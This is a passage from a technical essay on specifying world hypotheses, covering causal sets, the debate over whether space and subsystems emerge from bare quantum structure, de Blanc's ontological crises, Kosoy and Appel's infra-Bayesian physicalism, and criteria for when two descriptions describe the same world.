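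Rafael Sorkin, one of the founders of causal set theory, died on September 12, 2026. According to FQxI's *Rafael Sorkin, 1945–2026*, he predicted an "everpresent" cosmological constant nearly a decade before astronomers discovered in 1998 that the universe's expansion is accelerating. In quantum theory, the cosmological constant and the volume of spacetime are related as momentum and position are. If a region contains about V events, their number fluctuates by about √V, so the constant should fluctuate by about 1/√V in natural units. For the observable universe, 1/√V is close to the constant's measured value.

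Recent observations have made a changing value more plausible. *Why the DESI Results Should Not Be A Surprise* (Brandenberger, 2025) reports that data from the DESI galaxy survey, combined with other measurements, conflict with a constant value at more than three standard deviations. However, *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) finds that a constant still fits the survey's data well. Even clear evidence of change would not single out causal sets, because other theories also allow it.

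The theory still lacks a quantum law of growth. In FQxI's *Remembering Rafael Sorkin*, the cosmologist Niayesh Afshordi lists the quantum dynamics of causal sets among the hard open questions, along with why a smooth, four-dimensional spacetime emerges and whether the discreteness could leave observable traces. Another line of work, continued in *Sizes of witnesses in Covtree* (2026), removes birth labels from the start. It describes growth by specifying which finite, unlabeled sets occur as initial parts of the completed causal set, so its probabilities apply directly to causal sets without a birth order.

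## Sets of states with dynamics

A dynamical system consists of a set of states, each a possible condition of the whole world at one moment, and a rule for how they change. Since the rule alone allows many histories, a world hypothesis of this kind must also specify which state the world is in at some moment. Unlike a causal graph, which divides a world into many events and may lack a common clock, a dynamical system has a clock but need not divide the world into smaller parts.

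### Four kinds of rule

The rule can take several forms:

- A map gives every state one successor. In the three-cell ring, the map takes 100 to 010.
- A flow gives the state after any length of time, not only after whole steps. If a point moves around a circle at 120 degrees per second, its state is an angle θ, which becomes θ + 120t after t seconds. Anyone who looks once a second sees a loop of three states.
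- A table of transition probabilities gives the chance of each possible next state. If the ring sticks one time in ten, 100 leads to 010 with probability 0.9 and stays at 100 with probability 0.1.
- A unitary evolution changes a quantum state, which is a vector, while preserving its length. A simple example is a pair of complex numbers (a, b) with |a|² + |b|² = 1. If they belong to energies 0 and E, the pair becomes (a, b e^(−iEt)) after time t, in suitable units.

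A dynamical system contains more than a history. Starting from 100, the ring visits only three of its eight states, but the map also determines what would follow from the other five. Another map could match it on 100, 010 and 001 but leave the other five states unchanged. Both maps produce the same history from 100, so nobody inside the world could discover which one is the law. However, Beer's methods for finding agents, and Biehl and Polani's, rely on the transitions from unvisited states.

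A dynamical system also has less structure than a cellular automaton, because its states need not have parts or locations. The map would work just as well if we replaced the three-digit name "100" with A. Similarly, Carroll (2021) points out in *Reality as a Vector in Hilbert Space* that in classical physics we can describe N particles moving in three dimensions as a single point in a 6N-dimensional space, with three position and three momentum coordinates for each particle. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but we prefer the particle description because it makes clear that neighbours affect each other strongly, and because we see particles when we interact with the system.

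### The ring without its cells

If we replace the names of the ring's states with letters, only this remains:

```
A --> B --> C --> A        G --> G
D --> E --> F --> D        H --> H
```

One loop of three contains the states with one cell on, and the other contains the states with two cells on, but we can't tell from the arrows which is which. We can turn each loop to any of three positions, swap the loops, and swap G and H, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 ways to rearrange the states without changing any arrows. If the states keep their cells and digits, only the three rotations of the ring are possible.

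The same arrows therefore fit 36/3 = 12 different rings. One alternative keeps the usual names for five states but renames 110 as 011, 011 as 101, and 101 as 110. Patterns still move to the right in the new ring. Its cell 1 has the value of the old cell 1 when the old cell 2 is off, and of the old cell 3 when the old cell 2 is on. In the history 110, 011, 101 (written in the old names), the old cell 1 has the values 1, 0, 1 and the new cell 1 has the values 0, 1, 1, so the bridge rule "read cell 1" has no definite meaning until we choose a ring.

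### A vector and a list of energies

Carroll and Singh (2018), in *Mad-Dog Everettianism*, propose that our world is a bare dynamical system of the quantum kind. Its states are vectors in a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles but no other features. The Hamiltonian is the operator that determines how the vector changes. Each energy level Eₙ has its own direction in the space, if we assume that no two levels coincide, and the vector's component along that direction changes very simply:

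ψₙ(t) = ψₙ(0) e^(−iEₙt).

On this view, a list of energies and a list of components describe the world completely. Space, particles and fields are useful higher-level descriptions, like the description of many atoms as a fluid.

Carroll and Singh argue that physicists usually build a quantum theory from a classical one, but the world is presumably not built that way. Some quantum theories also correspond to more than one classical theory, and these can differ in their kinds of particle or number of spatial dimensions, so it may be arbitrary to include any one of them in the fundamental description. They also expect a finite region of space to need only finitely many dimensions of Hilbert space, because putting too much energy into the region would create a black hole.

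*On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory* (Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio, 2025) shows that the energy levels and the weights |ψₙ|² fix the Hamiltonian and the state up to isomorphism, so the bare structure contains nothing more than these numbers. If two such worlds have the same levels, a unitary transformation can match their energy directions. It can also rotate the phase of each component separately, so it can match the states too if the weights agree.

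In 't Hooft's quantum version of the ring's loop through 100, 010 and 001, each state has weight 1/3 on each of the three energy levels. The three moments are therefore identical as bare quantum structures. The same is true in general, because time changes the phases of the energy components but not their weights.

To recover ordinary physics, Carroll and Singh first look for a way to divide the Hilbert space into subsystems (a tensor product structure) so that each subsystem interacts with only a few others. They then use entanglement, the quantum connection between subsystems that have no separate states of their own, to define distance. Strongly entangled subsystems count as close together, and these distances eventually give a geometry. Finally, they separate objects from their environment by looking for a division in which entanglement between the two grows slowly. They call the program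 highly speculative and do not know how to make it agree with relativity.

The first step relies on a theorem from *Locality from the Spectrum* (2017). A random Hamiltonian usually has no division into subsystems that makes its interactions local, meaning that each involves only a few subsystems. When such a division exists, the energy levels generically determine it. The proof assumes that at least one local Hamiltonian has a unique division of this kind, and numerical simulations support this assumption. Exact locality matters because *Unveiling Order from Chaos by approximate 2-localization of random matrices* (2023) finds that even random Hamiltonians have a nearly local form.

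### Stoica's objection

Stoica (2021), in *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure*, argues that no procedure can recover space or subsystems uniquely from the Hamiltonian and the state alone. We can follow the argument using a procedure that picks out subsystems:

1. Evolution by one day leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged and turns today's state into tomorrow's.
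2. The procedure uses only the Hamiltonian and the state. Applied tomorrow, it must therefore give today's division, carried along by the same evolution.
3. Tomorrow's state is then related to tomorrow's division exactly as today's state is to today's. If two subsystems are unentangled today, their counterparts are unentangled tomorrow, so nothing observable ever changes.
4. To describe change, we must keep one division for all times. But the procedure gives a different one for each day, and nothing in the bare structure favours any of them.

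The conclusion applies to any structure that can distinguish physically different states. Stoica adds that the present state vector would represent the past and the future equally well.

A second argument counts symmetries, as we did for the ring. For ten qubits (two-state quantum systems), the transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian have at least 2^10 = 1,024 adjustable parameters, one phase for each energy level. The transformations that preserve the division into qubits have only 31. The rest produce other divisions in which the Hamiltonian looks exactly the same, and this family of divisions has at least 993 parameters. *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024) concludes that any method based on the energy levels alone yields infinitely many divisions.

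### What uniqueness requires

Soulas and colleagues reply that this does not contradict the 2017 theorem, which picks out a division only up to transformations that preserve the Hamiltonian. They defend this looser, relational uniqueness because applying one unitary transformation to everything in a theory leaves all its predictions the same. But they agree with Stoica that Carroll and Singh read too much into the theorem. Two divisions related by a transformation that preserves the Hamiltonian may still give the state different entanglement, and hence different distances between the same subsystems.

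They then prove that the Hamiltonian and the state together can single out one division of the space into subsystems. If all the energy levels differ and the state has some weight on each, only the identity transformation preserves both the Hamiltonian and the state. Applying a suitable polynomial in the Hamiltonian to the state then gives any vector in the space, so each vector can be labeled by its polynomial. A list of the entanglement of every vector, labeled this way, fits at most one division.

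The ring shows why the extra condition matters. If we mark 100 as the actual state, 010 can be identified as "the state one step later", and the number of rearrangements falls from 36 to 6. But the other loop can't be reached from 100, so its states get no addresses.

Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, objects that the list determines the division. If the list stays the same while the state changes, the entanglement never changes. To avoid this, one must either adjust the list at every moment to keep the division fixed, or apply it at a single privileged moment. Stoica compares this to fixing the electron's mass by hand and then claiming that it "emerges".

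A privileged moment seems tolerable in a hypothesis about the whole of history. We can use the state at that moment to define the subsystems and keep them for all other times. But the hypothesis then has to include the list and the choice of moment, since neither follows from the energies and weights. Soulas and colleagues present their theorem as a proof of principle. They admit that their condition has less physical meaning than locality, and they have to assume the number and sizes of the subsystems in advance.

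A more natural criterion might still succeed, although it may give several answers. In *A Search for Classical Subsystems in Quantum Worlds*, Adil, Rudolph and colleagues (2024) look for divisions of a fixed Hamiltonian in which some subsystems behave almost classically, and they allow for more than one such division. In *Causality from the spectrum*, Kushwaha, Loizeau and colleagues (2026) extend the search from subsystems to causal order.

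### Carrying a goal to a new set of states

An agent that replaces one set of states with another may also find that its goal no longer has a clear meaning. For example, it may aim to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the motion of atoms, and then adopt a quantum theory in which atoms are not basic objects. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Defining goals in terms of observations, as AIXI does, would avoid this, but de Blanc objects that we care about changes in the world, not the signals that stand for them.

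De Blanc's method translates the goal by matching the dynamics of the two models. Each model has finitely many hidden states, a table of transition probabilities for every action, and a table of what the agent senses in each state. A function φ translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and another function translates back. If we translate a new state into the old model, apply an action there, and translate the result back, we should get something close to what the new model predicts for the same action. We run the same test in the opposite direction, compare the sensor readings too, and choose the two functions that make the total mismatch smallest. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by the probabilities φ gives them.

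In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs of a search program was:

| New place | Old place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with probability about ½ each |
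| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The goal moves to the right end of the longer corridor, as expected. If the agent had wanted to stand at old place 2, new place 2 would have value 1 and new place 3 about ½.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. In the corridor, these provide most of the guidance for matching states, because the two ends look different and "left" means the same action in both models. A world hypothesis has no designated sensors or actions, so only its dynamics can be matched.

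Suppose we use the method to translate the goal "one cell on" from the ring to an unlabeled copy. All 36 rearrangements match the dynamics perfectly, but 18 of them turn the goal into "two cells on". De Blanc requires that the translation depend only on the structure of the models and be an isomorphism whenever the models are isomorphic. No single translation of the ring meets both requirements. An average of all 36 would depend only on structure, but would give all six states in the two loops the same value, ½.

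### The price of parts, places and names

We can restore what the bare ring lacks in three steps:

| What we add | Number of choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| A division into three cells | 6 | 2.6 |
| Which of a cell's two values means "on" | 2 | 1.0 |
| Which cell is the sensor | 3 | 1.6 |

If we treat all 36 combinations of these choices as equally likely, a fully labeled ring takes about 5.2 more bits to specify than the bare dynamics, so the labeled ring's prior weight is 36 times smaller.

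Quantum worlds need similar additions. *The prince and the pauper. A quantum paradox of Hilbert-space fundamentalism* (2023) completes the bare structure by adding subsystems and specifying which operator represents each observable quantity. Stoica argues that subsystems alone are not enough because, even when we know which part of the Hilbert space belongs to a particle, infinitely many operators have the same possible values as the particle's position.

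For ten qubits, an arbitrary division requires at least 993 numbers beyond the Hamiltonian. At ten bits of precision each, that is nearly 10,000 bits. But a universal prior depends on the length of the shortest program, and some divisions are easy to describe. Consider a chain of ten qubits with the Hamiltonian

H = J Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ + h Σ xᵢ,

where z and x are two standard quantities for each qubit, J is the strength of the interaction between neighbours, and h is the strength of an outside field. A short program can build this Hamiltonian and calculate its 1,024 energy levels. A program that stored the levels as a list would be much longer. The parts may therefore cost almost nothing, because the shortest description of the bare world already uses them.

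Omitting the parts also changes which descriptions count as the same world in a prior. We can rewrite the same chain using new qubits whose x quantities record whether neighbouring old qubits agree. Except at the ends of the chain, the Hamiltonian keeps its form, with J and h exchanged. The old and new qubits are different divisions into parts, and no symmetry of the Hamiltonian turns one into the other. A prior over worlds with parts therefore counts the two descriptions as separate worlds, while a prior over bare worlds adds their weights together if the states also match.

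Even without parts, the prior depends on whether the states have names. There are 40,320 reversible maps on eight named states, and 1,120 of them have the ring's pattern of loops. If every named map is equally likely, the pattern has probability 1/36. If we ignore names and treat all 22 patterns as equally likely, it has probability 1/22. The difference is far larger for a world where nothing changes, which has probability 1/40,320 with names and 1/22 without them.

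## Joint beliefs about physics and computations

De Blanc's method for carrying a goal to a new set of states fails on the unlabeled ring, because the arrows give no way to tell "one cell on" from "two cells on". *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, avoids this translation. Each hypothesis can have its own set of physical states, but the agent's goals depend on which computations the world carries out, which is something all hypotheses share. A world hypothesis therefore has to describe physics and computations together.

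### What a hypothesis contains

Kosoy and Appel start with a finite list of programs, each with finitely many possible outputs. A "computational universe" y assigns an output to every program on the list, and Γ is the set of all such assignments. If the list has two programs that each output one bit, Γ has four elements. Most elements of Γ are mathematically false. For example, an element may assign the output 16 to a program that computes 7 × 9. Γ includes these false assignments because an agent with limited time does not know what every program outputs.

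A hypothesis is a pair (Φ, Θ). Φ is a finite set of physical states, where a state can be a complete history of a world. For example, Φ could contain all the histories of a small cellular automaton, and another hypothesis could use quite different states. Θ is a joint belief about Γ and Φ that describes how the physical state depends on what the programs output.

Nothing in Φ is a sensor, so the hypothesis needs no bridge rule. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), an essay that credits Kosoy with its mathematics, illustrates the advantage with the strange prediction that a constant of nature will double if every pixel of the agent's camera shows the same color. Stating this takes few extra bits in a hypothesis about observations, whose basic terms include the pixels, but many in a hypothesis about physics, where the camera is a complicated arrangement of matter.

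### Sets of distributions

Θ is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. This form of belief comes from infra-Bayesianism, a theory for learners whose hypotheses may not include the true environment, as Kosoy explains in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An agent inside its world is in that position, because it cannot hold a full description of something larger than itself. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, the theory generalizes credal sets, the sets of distributions used in imprecise probability.

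Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Its belief contains every distribution in that range, and none of them is more likely than the others. The agent evaluates a plan by the worst distribution for that plan, so a bet that loses 1 on heads has an expected loss of 0.6.

The members of Θ are "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. If Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one. This lets us delete some possibilities and check whether what remains is still in Θ.

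### The bridge transform

Kosoy and Appel add a third item, α, to each pair of y and a physical state x to find out which programs a world runs. The set α contains the computational universes consistent with the physical facts. If every member of α gives 63 for 7 × 9, the world runs, or "realises", that computation. If some members give 16 and others 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody has worked it out on a calculator or laid out objects in seven rows of nine.

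The bridge transform, Br(Θ), is the set of all contributions θ over triples (y, α, x) that pass two tests:

1. Every triple with positive weight has y in α, so the physical facts never rule out the true outputs.
2. Take any function s that replaces each computational universe with another or leaves it alone. Change y to s(y) in every triple, delete the triples in which s(y) is not in α, and ignore α in the rest. The result must belong to Θ.

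In symbols, the second test is

pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ,

where (s × id)∗ makes the change, χ deletes and pr ignores α. The idea is that we may alter the outputs of programs freely, provided that we respect what physics has settled, and still have a situation the agent considers possible.

Consider one program that outputs 0 or 1, and two physical outcomes, A and B. The agent is wholly uncertain about the output but knows how physics depends on it:

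| Physical outcome | Probability if the output is 0 | Probability if the output is 1 | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Suppose the output is 0. The program is unrealised in triples where α is {0, 1}, so let such triples have weight u with outcome A and v with outcome B. The table limits u to 0.7 and v to 0.3. Now let s change every output to 1. This deletes the triples in which α is {0}, but the unrealised ones remain and must fit the column for output 1, so u can be at most 0.4 and v at most 0.6. Both pairs of limits apply, so the total weight of the unrealised triples is at most 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7.

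The other 0.3 is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, ½(|0.7 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.6|). Kosoy and Appel prove that when there is one program with two outputs, the largest probability that the program is unrealised is 1 minus this distance. If the output makes no difference to physics, the distance is 0 and the program can be unrealised with probability 1. If the outcome always reveals the output, the distance is 1 and the world certainly runs the program.

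With ordinary probability, we cannot distinguish a program that physics runs from one it ignores. Suppose physics ignores the program and the agent's only distribution gives each output probability ½. To treat the program as unrealised, we try α = {0, 1} throughout. Changing every output to 1 then gives output 1 a probability of 1, which contradicts the agent's distribution. The test also fails if we assign only part of the probability to α = {0, 1}, because moving that weight to one output raises its probability above ½. Only α = {0} and α = {1} pass, so the program counts as running although nothing depends on it. If Θ instead contains every distribution over the two outputs, it includes the altered belief and the test succeeds.

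### The ring and a recording of it

The law of the three-cell ring requires two small computations: a cell's next value when its left neighbour holds 0, and its next value when that neighbour holds 1. Suppose the agent is uncertain about both outputs but believes that the ring starts from 100 and evolves according to them. The history 100, 010, 001 fits only the correct outputs, 0 and 1, so the world runs both computations. If the ring starts from 000 and stays there, the second computation never affects anything and may be unrealised.

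An alternative hypothesis is that the world goes through 100, 010 and 001 whatever the two computations output, like the program that printed a stored string. The history is the same, but both computations may be unrealised. The joint belief therefore distinguishes a law from a recording, which the printed history alone does not. This difference also affects where the agent finds itself, because a fixed recording of a figure that happens to do what the agent would do need not run the agent's program, and so need not contain the agent.

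### From realised computations to decisions

The agent's loss is a function of y and α only. To evaluate a policy, it applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, discards the physical states, and averages the results using its prior weights ζᵢ:

Σ ζᵢ pr Br(Θᵢ).

Here pr keeps y and α and drops x. The agent then considers only the cases in which its program follows the policy, and takes the highest expected loss among them. It requires this match only for histories that are real memories, meaning the world has run the agent's program at every earlier stage. Otherwise the agent would be responsible for what a copy does after someone gives it a false past, and it could not learn from its memory.

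The order of the steps matters. Suppose the physical state is a bit that copies a program's output in one hypothesis and is the opposite bit in another. Each hypothesis alone implies that the world runs the program. If we treat the bits as the same set of states and mix the hypotheses equally, the bit no longer reveals the output, so the program may be unrealised. Keeping the two sets of states separate avoids this loss and means that Kosoy and Appel never have to decide which state in one hypothesis is "the same" as a state in another.

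Worlds with a sharp boundary between agent and environment provide a check on the new framework. For a broad class of these worlds, a selfish agent assigns each policy the same loss as in the older framework, provided that the environment does not simulate the agent on histories that never happen.

### Hidden detail, idle and otherwise

Replacing Φ with a more detailed set of states can add realised computations but never remove any. We can see how in the one-program example by splitting outcome A into two finer outcomes, A₁ and A₂:

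| Finer detail | Output | A₁ | A₂ | B | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the program | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| Records the output | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

The distance stays at 0.3 when A₁ and A₂ are equally likely whatever the program outputs. If A₁ instead occurs only with output 0 and A₂ only with output 1, the distance rises to 0.7, and the program is unrealised with probability at most 0.3.

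Kosoy and Appel prove both patterns in general. If we apply the bridge transform to the detailed hypothesis and then discard the finer detail, every contribution we get was already possible under the coarse hypothesis. If the detail depends on the programs only through the coarse state, so that someone who knew the coarse state could fill in the rest without running any more programs, then the facts about y and α are the same with or without the detail. The rule for filling in the detail can be a set of distributions, so the agent doesn't need definite probabilities for the detail.

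When two worlds differ only in unobservable structure, the difference can matter to the agent only if that structure depends on a computation. For example, a region might never exchange any signal with the rest of the world. If it contains random noise, the agent evaluates every policy as if the region did not exist. If it contains a computer running a program that runs nowhere else, the realised facts differ, and the agent may care.

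### The monotonicity principle

The bridge transform limits how much can be unrealised, but it never implies that a program is not running. If it allows a triple, it also allows the same triple with a smaller α that still contains y, and a smaller α means more realised facts. This follows from the results on finer detail, since examining the world more closely might always reveal something that depends on another program.

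Combined with the worst-case assumption, this restricts what the agent can want. Suppose an agent cares only about avoiding a red room, so it assigns a loss of 1 to being in one and 0 otherwise. Since it can never rule out that the world runs its program on the input "red room", it must also treat the absence of any such experience as a loss of 1. In general, the agent behaves as if running more computations never made things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. For a selfish agent, death is then the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can do no harm. The rule that counted only the best glider history is one way to satisfy the principle.

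Kosoy and Appel find this odd, because people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. They think the most likely explanation is that humans are not perfect physicalists, having evolved to treat their own minds as special. They also consider that the formalism may be wrong, that an agent can never be certain death is final, or that we should accept the consequences. They argue that an AI that adopted a person's goals in this form would still choose well in most realistic situations, but could go wrong if its only options were the destruction of everything and something even worse.

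The 2025 essay removes the principle with a "conservative" bridge transform. The transform first keeps only the contributions in which α is as large as the original tests allow, then adds the altered versions that the second test requires. A program therefore runs only to the extent that the hypothesis gives a reason for it to run. In the one-program example, the probability that the program is unrealised becomes exactly 0.7 instead of at most 0.7.

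With this change, becoming better informed can add possibilities, when it should only narrow them. Suppose there is a single physical state and the agent is wholly uncertain about a program's output. The conservative transform implies that the program is unrealised. If the agent then becomes certain that the output is 1, the program counts as running, which the vaguer belief had excluded. The same thing happens when the agent moves to finer states that record the output. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges the first of these failures but does not prove a counterpart to the theorem on idle detail. That theorem's conclusion does hold for the table above, where the conservative value stays at 0.7 if the detail is independent of the program.

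Kosoy maintains that the principle still reflects a limit on learning. An agent can learn that a program is running somewhere, but can hardly become confident that it is running nowhere.

### Whether realisation is objective

If Θ, the agent's belief, already includes a fact about computations, the bridge transform counts that fact as realised in every physical state. An agent that is certain what 2 + 2 equals must therefore hold that every world runs the calculation. This seems to make the computations a world runs depend on the agent's beliefs.

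Kosoy and Appel reply that the agent is part of the world, so once it has learned the fact, its own state is a record of that fact in the world. A second agent who knows that the first is rational has to agree. They suggest that realisation may be objective in this sense, and propose looking for a theorem showing that such agents would come to agree. The reply is less convincing for hypotheses in which the agent does not exist, which the theory explicitly allows. Such a world may contain no record of the fact the agent knows, yet under the transform the fact still counts as realised there.

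A more basic doubt is whether a world includes both a physical state and a table of what programs output. Kosoy accepts that it does and holds that a physical theory means nothing until we join it to beliefs about computations. She has renamed the theory "formal computational realism" to bring it closer to academic philosophers' terms. She defends the idea by arguing that it leads to a coherent mathematical theory that meets reasonable requirements. That makes it a candidate, but someone who doubts that computations belong in the description of a world has no independent reason to accept it.

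### Learning and the missing prior

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes monotonicity and identifies the lack of a theory of learning as the largest remaining gap. Kosoy has outlined a theory in which the agent learns about computations by running simulations but keeps a fixed prior about the physical world, where a single experiment can do irreversible damage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, 2026) tests the underlying form of belief on reinforcement learning, which is a different problem from deciding what a world is.

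The theory also lacks a natural simplicity prior. The weights ζᵢ can take any values that sum to 1, and Kosoy and Appel leave finding a counterpart to Solomonoff's prior to future research. Solomonoff's own prior is a poor substitute. A hypothesis about observations that expresses the physicalist agent's beliefs would have to include the agent's source code. If the agent is highly intelligent, that code is long, so the prior would give the hypothesis very little weight.

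The theorem on idle detail does not by itself determine how many times a world is counted, because that also depends on the prior. When the detail is idle, a hypothesis with the states A and B and one with the states A₁, A₂ and B lead to the same facts about computations, so the agent adds their weights. If the prior lists a thousand versions of the idle detail, the agent adds a thousand weights. Putting the prior directly on beliefs about y and α would instead list the case once. Kosoy has suggested that the two approaches might give about the same result, but this is a conjecture.

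She has also sketched a prior of the second type. Each hypothesis is a program that can look up outputs in two computational universes, y and y′, and receives both random bits and bits with no known probabilities. The program decides whether y′ belongs to α when y is true, and may answer no only after finding a program whose outputs differ between the two universes. The sketch has no separate set of physical states. However, many programs can make the same decisions, so a prior that weights them by length still adds up several descriptions of one belief.

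## When two descriptions describe the same world

A prior over worlds needs a criterion for when two descriptions describe the same world, and that criterion can change the probabilities. The three-cell ring, for example, has eight histories, one for each starting state. If rotating the cells does not make a new world, the histories starting from 100, 010 and 001 are one world, as are those starting from 110, 011 and 101, which leaves four worlds. If exchanging 0 and 1 everywhere does not make a new world either, only two remain, one that never changes and one that does.

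Suppose that all worlds are equally likely, and call a cell "on" if it holds a 1:

| What counts as the same world | Number of worlds | Probability that nothing ever changes | Probability that exactly one cell is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only an identical history | 8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Also a rotated copy | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Also a copy with 0 and 1 exchanged | 2 | 1/2 | No answer |

The criterion therefore affects what a reasoner should expect and which questions have answers, as well as how we talk about worlds. Under the last criterion, a history with one cell on and its copy with two cells on are the same world, so there is no fact about which of them is real.

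These numbers assume that we merge the histories first and then divide the probability equally. If we instead gave each history a weight of 1/8 and added the weights of those we merged, the probability that nothing ever changes would stay at 1/4.

### Six criteria

The criteria below are ordered roughly from finest to coarsest. Each example is a pair of descriptions that count as one world under its own criterion but as two under the criterion above it.

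| Criterion | Two descriptions give the same world if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same program text | The programs match symbol by symbol | A program and an exact copy |
| Same output | The programs print the same history, symbol by symbol | A program that calculates the ring's history from its law, and one that prints a stored string |
| Isomorphic histories | A one-to-one translation preserves all the structure of the histories | The histories that start from 100 and 010 |
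| Intertranslatable theories | Each theory can define the other's terms, or their models match in a looser sense | Rings whose patterns move right and left, if direction is part of the structure |
| Bisimilar dynamics | Matched states give the same readings and can always match each other's next steps | A loop of three states that read 0, 1, 0, and a loop of six that read 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Observational equivalence | No observer inside the worlds could tell them apart | A world that settles a chance event early, and one that settles it late |

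*Morita Equivalence* (Barrett and Halvorson, 2015) defines an isomorphism as a matching between the elements of two structures in which a relation holds among some elements exactly when it holds among their counterparts. In the ring, the elements are cells and moments, and the relations could be "is just to the right of", "is one step after" and "is on at". Rotation preserves all three relations, so there are four worlds. If we also name the cells, a matching must send cell 1 to cell 1, and there are eight worlds again.

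### Translating between theories

Several philosophers in the first two thirds of the twentieth century held that two theories are equivalent if they always make the same predictions. Weatherall (2018) explains in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics* that Clark Glymour and W. V. Quine proposed a stricter test in the 1970s. Under their test, equivalent theories must be intertranslatable, meaning that every claim in one has a counterpart in the other that is true under the same conditions.

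Glymour made this precise with definitional equivalence, a relation between theories in formal logic. A theory consists of a vocabulary and a set of axioms, and its models are the structures that satisfy the axioms. We can add a new term p to a theory by giving a definition of the form

for all x, p(x) if and only if φ(x),

where φ uses only the old vocabulary. Two theories are definitionally equivalent if we can add definitions of each theory's terms to the other so that the enlarged theories have exactly the same models. For example, one theory of ordering may use "less than" and another "less than or equal to". Each relation is definable from the other, so the theories are equivalent.

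The same method connects a ring whose patterns move right to one whose patterns move left, if we swap the definitions of "right" and "left" in one theory. It also connects a history with one cell on to one with two cells on, if we swap "on" and "off". These connections reduce the count from four worlds to two.

But such definitions need not preserve what the terms mean. Weatherall repeats an objection by the philosopher Lawrence Sklar and illustrates it with the mathematics of Brownian motion, which can describe a grain of pollen in a fluid or the price of a stock. Replacing "position" with "price" translates one theory into the other, although they have different subjects. A less obvious case is T-duality in string theory, which matches a theory in which space has radius R to one in which it has radius 1/R, in suitable units. Dean Rickles holds that dual theories describe the same structure,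 while Jeremy Butterfield replies that R and 1/R are different radii.

A translation between physical theories should therefore preserve their predictions too. This requirement also keeps the six criteria in order. Without it, two theories could count as intertranslatable even though an observer would see 0 in one world and 1 in the other.

### Matching whole collections of models

Definitional equivalence is too strict for some purposes because it does not allow definitions of new kinds of object. For example, one can build Euclidean geometry from points alone or from lines alone, but these versions are not definitionally equivalent. Barrett and Halvorson propose a looser relation, Morita equivalence, which allows such definitions. *Are General Relativity and Teleparallel Gravity Theoretically Equivalent?* (2024) ranks categorical equivalence as looser still.

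Weatherall arrived at categorical equivalence through a dispute about gravity. In the usual version of Newton's theory, a gravitational field makes bodies accelerate. Another version has no field, and bodies follow the straightest possible paths through a curved spacetime. Each model of the usual version gives one curved model, but several different fields give the same curved model. Glymour concluded that the theories are not equivalent, because a curved model cannot be translated back uniquely.

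Weatherall objects that the same argument would count electromagnetism as two theories. Physicists describe it either by the electric and magnetic fields or by potentials from which they calculate the fields. Many potentials give the same fields, but physicists use the two descriptions interchangeably because they take such potentials to describe the same situation. A criterion for equivalence should therefore depend on how a theory's models are related, as well as on what the models are.

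To do this, we represent a theory by a category, which consists of its models and arrows between them. The arrows are maps that preserve structure. A translation sends models to models and arrows to arrows, and it is an equivalence if it meets three conditions:

- Every arrow between two translated models comes from an arrow between the originals.
- Different arrows between the same two models stay different.
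- Every model of the second theory is isomorphic to the translation of some model of the first.

For example, take the ring's eight histories as models and its rotations as arrows, and translate each history into the number of cells that are on. Each number has a single arrow, from itself to itself. The translation fails the second condition, because 000 has three rotations (by zero, one and two places) and all of them become the same arrow. We can no longer tell from the number 0 that there are three cells. If we keep only the rotation by zero places, the translation fails the first condition instead, because 100 and 010 both become the number 1 but no arrow connects them.

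We must therefore decide which histories are equivalent before applying the test. We can use the test to check whether two theories treat the same histories as equivalent, but not to determine whether two histories that differ only by a rotation are the same world.

Barrett and Halvorson consider categorical equivalence too liberal. If we replaced each model of a theory with a featureless point and copied the arrows, the result would count as equivalent to the original. Laurenz Hudetz suggests also requiring that each model be definable from its counterpart. Kevin Coffey doubts that any formal test can succeed, because whether two theories are the same depends on what we take them to claim about the world. Weatherall agrees that interpretation matters but replies that interpretations can also take several forms, so we would still have to decide when two of them are the same.

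### Matching steps and readings

Bisimulation compares worlds by what can happen next in them. *On the origins of bisimulation and coinduction* (Sangiorgi, 2009) reports that researchers discovered it independently in computer science, modal logic and set theory. A bisimulation is a relation between the states of two systems. Whenever it relates x to y, both states must give the same reading, every possible successor of x must be related to some successor of y, and every possible successor of y must have some successor of x related to it. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them.

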